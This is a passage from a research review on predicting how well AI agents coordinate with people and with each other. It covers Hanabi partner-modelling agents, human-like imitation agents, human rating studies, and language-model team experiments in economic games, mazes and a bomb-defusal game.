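In Ring, the difference between TALENTS and the best response is within the margin of error, but TALENTS clearly won there with two other training pools. In Forced Coordination, it lost to the best response with all three pools. That kitchen strictly divides the duties between the cooks, and the researchers suspect that unhelpful generated partners left the agent with too few rewards to learn the task properly. In a study with 119 people and three of the kitchens, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either of the other agents.

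Adaptation explains only part of the advantage. In the Open kitchen, the version with 11 types scored 866, and a version with a single type, which has no choice to make, scored 651. The single best response scored between 427 and 470, depending on the training pool, so training with generated partners seems to help considerably even when the agent can't identify them. Scores did not rise steadily with the number of types, and the version with four types scored slightly lower than the version with one.

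TALENTS addresses one cause of the Hanabi meta-agent's failure by predicting actions in the current situation instead of comparing averages from different pairings. It doesn't encode a stranger's play directly, because play that differs from the training data can produce unreliable representations. It still generalises only to partners that resemble those in the data. The eight numbers also have no obvious meaning, so a person can't inspect them as easily as a hint rate.

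Other tests of learned partner representations have been less favourable. *JaxAHT* compared several training methods, using equal amounts of compute, in Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-gathering game. No method was consistently best, and inferring a representation of the partner helped mainly in tasks where partners take distinct roles. Overcooked often has such roles, but in Hanabi both players do the same job, and the difficulty is often in interpreting hints.

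## Predicting how agents work with people

Testing an agent with people takes so long that researchers often use programs that imitate people instead. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides two such programs for two-player Hanabi and lets other teams test an agent with them for 1,000 games. It also uses communicativeness and IPP to check how closely the programs' play resembles human play, and therefore reports both descriptors for a large group of skilled players.

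### Building a human-like partner

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games played by people who follow the H-Group conventions. They first trained neural networks to predict a player's next move from everything that player had seen. These networks imitate people well in familiar positions but can make serious mistakes in others. The two networks the researchers kept scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of their self-play games.

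The researchers then trained each imitator further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from its original play:

loss = (1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × KL(imitator, agent)

As before, KL measures how far apart the two policies are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In self-play, the finished agent with λ at 0.3 averaged 22.55 and the one with λ at 0.2 averaged 22.97. Each scored zero in at most one game in a thousand.

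The researchers had three main checks that the finished agents still played like people. One used human games that they had kept out of the training data. Each agent's preferred move matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, against about 67 per cent for the imitators, and the person's move was among its four likeliest 95 per cent of the time. Another check paired the finished agents with the imitators. The imitators scored more with them than with copies of themselves, which suggests that the extra training had kept the human conventions. The third check compared descriptors:

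| Source of the games | IPP | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| First human-like agent | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Second human-like agent | 0.44 | 0.48 |

None of these checks involved people playing with the finished agents, which the researchers regard as the ultimate validation.

### The same averages with different conventions

Agents M and N had matching descriptors but opposite colour codes, so matching descriptors do not establish that two players share conventions. The same could happen with human conventions. Under the H-Group system, a hint that covers several previously unhinted cards, but not the player's oldest unhinted card, is about the leftmost of them. Suppose such a hint covers a red 1 and the red 4 to its right. An H-Group player plays the red 1. A player who takes such hints to be about the rightmost card plays the red 4, and the team loses a life. Either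 way, the play counts as 0.5 towards IPP and the hint counts once towards the partner's communicativeness.

The researchers also checked every move of one 66-turn game and found that the agents broke the H-Group conventions on eight turns. This does test what hints mean, but one game is a small sample.

Matching the human values means less if an agent with other conventions could easily match them too. Communicativeness is probably easy to match, since the strong learned agents in *The Hanabi Challenge* all hint at nearly the same rate. The match on IPP is more informative, because the best rule-based agents have much higher values. But an average can hide variation among players. If half the players had an IPP of 0.30 and half had 0.58, the average would be 0.44, and an agent at 0.44 would resemble none of them.

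In a separate experiment, the researchers varied λ from 0 to 0.7 and kept everything else the same, which produced agents that could have served as a control. The agent with no penalty (λ = 0) never scored zero in 5,000 self-play games, but it coordinated poorly with the imitator and matched only 33 per cent of human moves. The researchers do not report its IPP or communicativeness. If these were also near 0.44 and 0.47, the match in the table would be almost no evidence of shared conventions.

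### Agreement with human moves

They do not report descriptors for the agents on the challenge's leaderboard either, in the main results or the appendix, so the descriptors remain untested as predictors of those scores. The published numbers do allow a rough test of policy similarity. Three of the methods learned from 1,000 human games, and the share of human moves that each one matches is a form of action agreement:

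| Method | Human moves matched | Average score with the human-like agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46% | 2.12 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a penalty | 40% | 12.76 |
| Training to play well with the imitator | 25% | 19.41 |

Ranking the agents by agreement reverses their ranking by score, probably because they differ in skill. The imitator had so few games to learn from that it often meets positions it cannot handle, and it scored zero in at least half of its games. The agent in the bottom row learned to work with human-like play without copying it.

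The results were different in the experiment with λ, where all eight agents played well with copies of themselves. The two that did badly with the imitator, with λ at 0 and 0.01, also matched the fewest human moves, 33 and 43 per cent. The other six matched between 57 and 67 per cent. Agreement with human moves therefore seems to be a useful guide among competent agents but a poor one when skill varies widely. These eight agents would also suit a direct comparison between agreement and behavioural descriptors, since they differ only in how far training let them drift from human play.

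### Why the rule-based landscape does not fit people

Skilled people average about 23 points at an IPP of 0.44, whereas the best agents evolved in 2020 scored about 20 at 0.70 to 0.80. The human average may be slightly too high. None of the 101,096 games has a score of zero, so the data probably either omit games that ended on a third lost life or count the points scored in them. Even so, people did very well in a range of IPP where the rule-based agents did not.

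The supply of hints helps explain the difference. At an IPP of 0.44, a team that plays 23 cards knows about 20 attributes of those cards in total. At 0.75 it would know about 35, although it can give at most 29 hints in a game. A hint can cover several cards, so 35 is possible, but reaching it leaves fewer hints for protecting valuable cards. Players with good conventions need less literal information for each play.

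The score for a descriptor value therefore depends on the conventions of the agents that produced the landscape. Someone who looked up a skilled person in the rule-based grid would expect a weak and possibly reckless player. The response table built from that grid could also match that person with an unsuitable agent, because it often pairs players whose IPP is near 0.50 with an agent that hints at almost every opportunity. H-Group players expect every hint either to make a card playable or to save one from being discarded. They would interpret the surplus hints the same way and might play useless cards as a result.

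The human data also give only one average, so they don't show how people's scores change with IPP. If Canaan and colleagues are right that beginners wait for full information, people with a higher IPP could score lower, at least over part of the range.

An observer might be able to tell an expert from a reckless player by also recording how often plays succeed when the player knows at most one attribute, because the expert's plays would usually succeed and the reckless player's would often fail. This success rate would partly reflect skill and the quality of the partner's hints, so it would need the same checks as the other descriptors.

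### Measuring agents without people

Siu and colleagues tested whether measurements from games between programs can predict what people think of an agent. They selected eight agents: one that moves at random, two rule-based programs called HolmesBot and SmartBot, three trained with Off-Belief Learning, one with Other-Play, and one with Any-Play, a method that rewards diversity during training. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two agents, without knowing which agents they were. They then answered six questions about each agent, such as whether they trusted it and understood its intentions, and the sum of the answers is the teamwork rating.

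The main measures, apart from self-play scores, were:

- Cross-play with unrelated agents, the average score with agents produced by other methods.
- Action entropy, which shows how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the 20 possible actions. The formula is −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of turns on which the agent takes action a. It gives 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and about 3.0 for one that uses every action equally.
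- Response entropy, the same formula applied to the 400 combinations of a partner's action and the agent's response.
- Instantaneous coordination, which shows how much one player's action reveals about the next player's. The formula is Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))], where p(a, b) is how often action b follows action a. It gives 0 if the two actions are unrelated.
- Dominated moves, which are clearly worse than another available move. The researchers counted how often an agent discarded a card it knew was playable and how often it played a card it knew was unplayable.

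The measures do not include communicativeness or IPP, but some have similar limitations. For example, agents M and N would have the same instantaneous coordination in self-play. If each agent gives its two hints equally often and its copy always responds correctly, the value for those exchanges is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever code the agent uses.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the teamwork rating:

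| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the person's own games | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Cross-play with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058 |

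Including the random agent changes almost every result. It scores badly and people dislike it, so any measure that separates it from the others looks like a good predictor. Without it, cross-play with unrelated agents has almost no relationship with the ratings. Instantaneous coordination still has the highest correlation, but the researchers fitted a curve to it and straight lines to everything else. A curve with an adjustable peak can fit seven agents more closely than a line can, which gives instantaneous coordination an advantage in the comparison.

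In the bottom row, people seem to prefer agents that knowingly play bad cards. The researchers explain that the random agent and HolmesBot lose so early that they rarely learn which of their cards are unplayable. Without these two agents, the correlation was −0.155. Communicativeness avoids this problem because it counts only turns on which the agent has a token. A better measure of dominated moves would likewise count only turns on which the agent could make one.

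Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards on one more turn in a hundred lowers an agent's rating by 9 points, on a scale of about 35 points. This extrapolates beyond their data, because the rates for all agents except the random one range only from about 0 to 0.5 per cent of turns, which would correspond to a difference of about 4.5 points.

Better evidence about dominated moves comes from a button that people could press when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 per cent came after the agent had played a card that its own information showed was unplayable. In games between programs, such moves made up about 1 per cent of turns or less. This evidence comes from comparing individual moves, so it depends less on which eight agents the researchers chose.

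### Hundreds of ratings but only eight agents

Every measure except the score in the person's own games has a single value for each agent, so the 482 ratings from 241 people are compared with only eight values of each measure. Doubling the number of people would make the p-values much smaller, even though there would still be only eight agents. The researchers warn that their large sample contributes to the low p-values, but the small number of agents is a more serious problem.

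A rough calculation shows that a meaningless measure could easily pass the test. Among the seven non-random agents, instantaneous coordination accounts for 0.332², or 11 per cent, of the variation in ratings, so differences between agents must account for at least that much. With about 400 ratings, a correlation of 0.15 is enough to meet the researchers' threshold of p < 0.0028. Assigning arbitrary numbers to the seven agents would produce a correlation of at least 0.15, in either direction, about three times in ten, whereas the threshold implies about three times in a thousand.

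The measures may still be useful despite the low correlations. People rate the same agent differently, and no measure of the agent can predict those disagreements. If differences between agents made up 20 per cent of the variation in ratings, even a measure that perfectly predicted every agent's average rating would have a correlation of only √0.20, or about 0.45, with individual ratings.

A fairer test would shuffle the measures among the agents and keep each agent's ratings together, as in the earlier test of pair scores. It would also need more agents, about 20 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between a measure and the agents' average ratings. The same 241 people could have rated 20 agents about 24 times each.

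### Good scores and good partners

A measure that predicts how much a mixed team will score may not predict whether the person will like the agent. In the 2025 study, cross-play among programs was a misleading guide to scores with people. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents averaged about 16 points with unrelated agents, and the three Off-Belief Learning agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8, but the Off-Belief Learning agents scored higher with people. The pool contained several relatives of the Other-Play agent, which may have raised its cross-play average. Off-Belief Learning also came first on the initial leaderboard of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, with 21.04 points, while a different version of Other-Play scored 13.91.

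*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest evidence that people can prefer one agent to another even when their scores are similar. In the experiment, 29 people played three games each with SmartBot and an Other-Play agent. The scores did not differ significantly, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest difference. People still preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions that compared the agents directly, all except the one about mental workload.

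Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, but all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than beginners did on several questions, but the two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Predicting which agent someone will prefer may therefore require information about the person as well as the agent.

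Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games each with a person, the rule-based agent Piers and a Rainbow agent that had trained with Piers. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a six-point scale, and the averages were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for Rainbow. Before giving their ratings, they learned whether their partner was a person or a program. This may have affected the small gap between the person and Piers, but it is less likely to explain the large gap between the two programs.

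The result fits the idea that training with one partner produces an agent that others find hard to work with. It can't show which behaviour people disliked, because any measure on which the two programs differ would separate them equally well. The questionnaire draws on a list of qualities that includes "communicativeness", but there the word means being informative, polite and aware of context, rather than giving hints often.

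Disliking an agent may also lower scores over time. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 experiment, some people reported a low mental workload with the Other-Play agent because they had given up on working with it. After the agent ignored several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A person who stops choosing hints carefully will probably score lower in later games, but participants in these experiments played only two to four games with each partner, too few to show a lasting decline.

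## Predicting the performance of language-model teams

Language models can talk to each other in ordinary sentences, so their teams don't have to rely on coded hints. Developers still have to choose which models to put together, and testing a full team is slow and expensive. A cheap behavioural test that predicted a team's performance would save them much of that work.

### Six games and a science project

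*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) measures how 41 language models behave in six games from behavioural economics. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained networks, and have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. By default, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five, and the researchers ran each game 50 times.

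| Game | Choice and payoff | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 10. Earn twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus your own. | Average effort, which shows trust that everyone else will work hard |
| Common-Pool Resource | Take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. What remains triples, and all ten players share it. | Average taken, which shows (lack of) restraint |
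| Common-Pool Resource with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay 1 token to cost a groupmate 2. | Average taken when groupmates can punish |
| Collective Risk | Give up to 10 tokens in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 100, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of losing their savings. | Average given per round towards a shared target |
| O-Ring | Withdraw up to 10 units from a pool of 200, at a cost. A group's output multiplies its members' withdrawals, so a single zero ruins it. | Average withdrawn for joint production |
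| Public Goods | Divide 10 tokens between yourself, your group and all ten players. | Average given to the group |

The researchers then had the models analyse datasets and write scientific reports. The four tasks covered animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. Data, modelling, evaluation and writing teams worked in sequence, with two or three agents each and one shared budget. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

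All the agents in each project were copies of one model, so the study tests whether a profile predicts how well a team of copies will perform. It can't show whether two different models would work well together. Unlike the Hanabi work, it predicts performance on one task from behaviour in another. This is harder, but it avoids using a descriptor that partly measures the result it is meant to predict.

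### Allowing for noisy measurements

A language model's average over 50 games is only an estimate of how it usually behaves. Kumar and colleagues estimated each model's underlying tendency with a Bayesian measurement-error model, which gives less weight to noisy averages. Suppose models average an effort of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and one model's measured effort is 9 with a standard error of 1. The best estimate of its tendency is 5 + (9 − 5) × 2²/(2² + 1²), or 8.2.

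The estimated tendencies then enter an equation for the report scores:

score = constant + effects of the six tendencies + effects of the conditions + effects of general ability + noise

The conditions include the task, the budget and the team size. The controls for general ability are model size, whether the model reasons at length before answering, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

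These are the estimated changes in the report scores when a model is one standard deviation higher on a descriptor and everything else is equal, with 95 per cent intervals:

| Descriptor | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
| Common-Pool taken | −0.065 (−0.082 to −0.047) | 0.651 (0.597 to 0.705) | 0.043 (−0.041 to 0.130) |
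| Taken, with sanctions | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.520 (−0.578 to −0.464) | 0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |
| Collective Risk given | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | 0.013 (0.010 to 0.015) | −0.023 (−0.027 to −0.019) |
| O-Ring withdrawn | −0.023 (−0.028 to −0.017) | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) |
| Public Goods given | −0.052 (−0.070 to −0.034) | 0.151 (0.108 to 0.194) | −0.268 (−0.342 to −0.195) |

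Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative tendencies predict team performance even after accounting for general ability. However, more cooperative behaviour does not always predict better performance. For example, models that give more to their group in the Public Goods game write less accurate and less complete reports.

The O-Ring result is the most consistent, and the researchers interpret it as a benefit of conserving shared resources. But withdrawing units is also how a player contributes. Both groups fail if all ten players withdraw 5 units and succeed if they all withdraw 6, and anything more is waste. A straight-line fit can't distinguish a model that stops at 6 from one that withdraws 2 and lets its group fail.

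The two largest effects in the table, 0.651 and −0.520, are probably overstated. They are for two nearly identical games, so most models that take a lot in one presumably take a lot in the other, and the two effects largely cancel. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only 0.13 in quality. When the researchers estimated the tendencies without using the report scores, the two effects shrank to 0.418 and −0.261, while most of the other estimates changed little.

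The intervals are probably too narrow. There are 3,473 observations but only 41 models, and the published equation has no term for differences in strength between models that its predictors don't explain, so it treats the 85 or so results from each model as independent. If these differences made up a tenth of the unexplained variation, the intervals should be roughly three times as wide. The wider intervals would still exclude zero for the O-Ring effects, but not for the link between Weakest-Link effort and accuracy.

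The controls also don't fully settle whether the games measure cooperation or understanding. Some small models gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in Collective Risk, when 1 token each would have reached the target, but the same models also took nearly everything from the common pool. The researchers think these models fail to tell the games apart, so their high contributions may not reflect generosity. A stronger test would be to predict the reports of models that were not used to fit the equation.

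### Strangers in a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, paired different models. Two agents receive copies of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with about half of the squares hidden. They talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go when they stop. A pair that stops two steps from the end of an eight-step route scores 0.75.

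The researchers tested 32 models alone and paired with copies of themselves. About half solved the full maze almost perfectly alone, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial maps. Nearly all did reliably worse still when paired with a copy. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone but averaged 0.39 when paired with a copy, and only 1 per cent of those pairs reached the goal. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88.

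Some failures resemble those of Hanabi agents with opposite colour codes. In one dialogue between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Hanabi agents that play with copies of themselves already share conventions, but these language models had to agree on a notation in every new conversation. A model's score when paired with its copy therefore partly measures how well it establishes a convention.

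That may be why the score predicts mixed pairs so well. The paper's tables give results in both speaking orders for 33 pairs of different models. Averaged over the two orders, a pair's score correlates at about 0.95 with the mean of the two models' scores with their own copies. Solo ability predicts pair scores less well, as the contrast between o3 and GPT-4.1 mini shows. The skill baseline is as strong here as among rule-based Hanabi programs.

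A few pairs clearly beat that baseline. Grok 4 and Grok 3 scored 0.84 together, compared with a mean of 0.67 when each was paired with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 also beat the baseline by about 0.15 with each of two partners, but its score with a copy was artificially low because the copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't follow.

The score also depends on which model speaks first. In 25 of the 33 pairs, it was higher when the model that did better with a copy of itself started, and the average advantage over all 33 was 0.07. The largest difference was for Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 0.74 together when Grok started and 0.42 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the quoted dialogues, o3 opens by specifying a coordinate system and sharing its map. When GPT-4.1 mini opens with a vaguer message, o3 partly copies its style. Weaker pairs scored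 substantially higher when o3 wrote just their opening message.

Davidson and colleagues also scored how thoroughly each pair established common ground, such as by sharing maps and agreeing on the start and goal. Across 53 pairs, including models paired with copies of themselves, this score correlated with the result at 0.69. The scores and results came from the same dialogues, so this isn't yet a prediction. Predicting o3's results would also require measuring its thoroughness with several partners, because it behaves differently when its partner starts.

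### Different roles and different errors

Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026), in *GPTNT*, tested all 25 combinations of five models in the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. The Defuser sees a bomb but has no instructions, and the Expert has the manual but can't see the bomb. Each combination attempted 110 simple bombs, with the clock paused while the models wrote. The share defused ranged from 6 to 41 per cent across combinations.

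Most of this variation comes from how good each model is in each role. Adding the Defuser's average to the Expert's average accounts for about 83 per cent of it, and luck would produce roughly two-fifths of the rest. Compatibility between models may explain some of what remains. For example, Gemini 3 Flash defused 37 per cent of bombs as the Defuser with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the Expert, about 10 points more than their averages imply. The researchers' own example is weaker because it rests on a difference of only six bombs. In it, Gemini did better with InternVL than with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 is usually the better Expert.

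Tests of individual skills did not reliably predict how well a model performed in a team. Gemini had the highest average score both on questions about the manual and on questions about images of the bomb, but it performed much worse than Sonnet and GPT-5.2 as a Defuser.

Behaviour also changed with the partner, as it did in Hanabi. Parekh and colleagues measured the share of game steps with a message, which is close to communicativeness. The share was 22.5 per cent when Sonnet played with a copy of itself, but 34.0 per cent when Sonnet was the Defuser for another model. For GPT-5.2, the same change lowered the share from 35.5 to 27.1 per cent. These figures count messages from both players, so part of the change comes from the new partner's messages.

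Similarity can also be a disadvantage. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selects teams of three models that answer multiple-choice questions separately and then combine their answers. Teams chosen partly for making different mistakes were 75.5 per cent accurate, compared with 74.7 per cent for teams chosen on individual accuracy alone and about 71.9 per cent for random teams. These models never talk to each other, so they don't benefit from shared conventions, and a model that repeats its teammates' errors adds little.

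### Does a model's profile stay the same?

A new instruction can change a language model's behaviour without retraining. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their games and compared how far the models were from the best outcome for the group, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is purely selfish play. The average changed by only 0.007. This doesn't establish that each model keeps its profile, because some models could have become more selfish while others became less so.

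Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, used a more demanding test. They described each of seven economic decision problems in many ways without changing the payoffs. They then fitted a simple model to a language model's choices under some descriptions and used it to predict the language model's choices under another. The predictions were often worse than those of a simple model fitted directly to choices under the new description. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was more consistent than the other language models. Asking the others to reason step by step helped on average, but not in every case.

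Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, seems to matter less. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports qualitatively the same decision patterns at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), temperature had little effect on how well groups coordinated. The value of a numerical descriptor could still shift appreciably with temperature.

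Changing the model version may affect behaviour more than rewording does. After allowing for size and mathematical ability, Kumar and colleagues estimate that Gemma 4 models play 0.14 closer to the group's best outcome than Gemma 3 models. This is about 20 times the effect of rewording, although the intervals for the two families overlap. The three generations of Qwen models differed less. A profile is therefore safest to use for the exact model version it was measured on.

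### A direct test of fit

A direct test would combine the two kinds of study by measuring each model's profile in the economic games, then pairing different models on a task such as the maze. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 20 runs of each game are enough for a reliable profile, which takes roughly half an hour per model. Testing the pairs would take much more work, because twenty models make 190 mixed pairs, and 100 dialogues in each speaking order would come to 38,000 dialogues.

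The profiles should predict the part of a pair's score that remains after accounting for each model's ability in each role. *LLM Chemistry Estimation for Multi-LLM Recommendation* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the change in one model's usefulness when another is present. The profiles' predictions should be compared with those based on policy similarity and on measures from short conversations. *The Geometry of Dialogue* (2025), for instance, groups models by how coherent their pairwise conversations are.

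The researchers should fix the model versions, repeat the games with several wordings, and test the predictor on pairs of models from developers absent from the training data. They could also create clashes deliberately, as with the colour-swapped twins in Hanabi, by telling one copy of a model to write positions as row then column and the other to write them as column then row.
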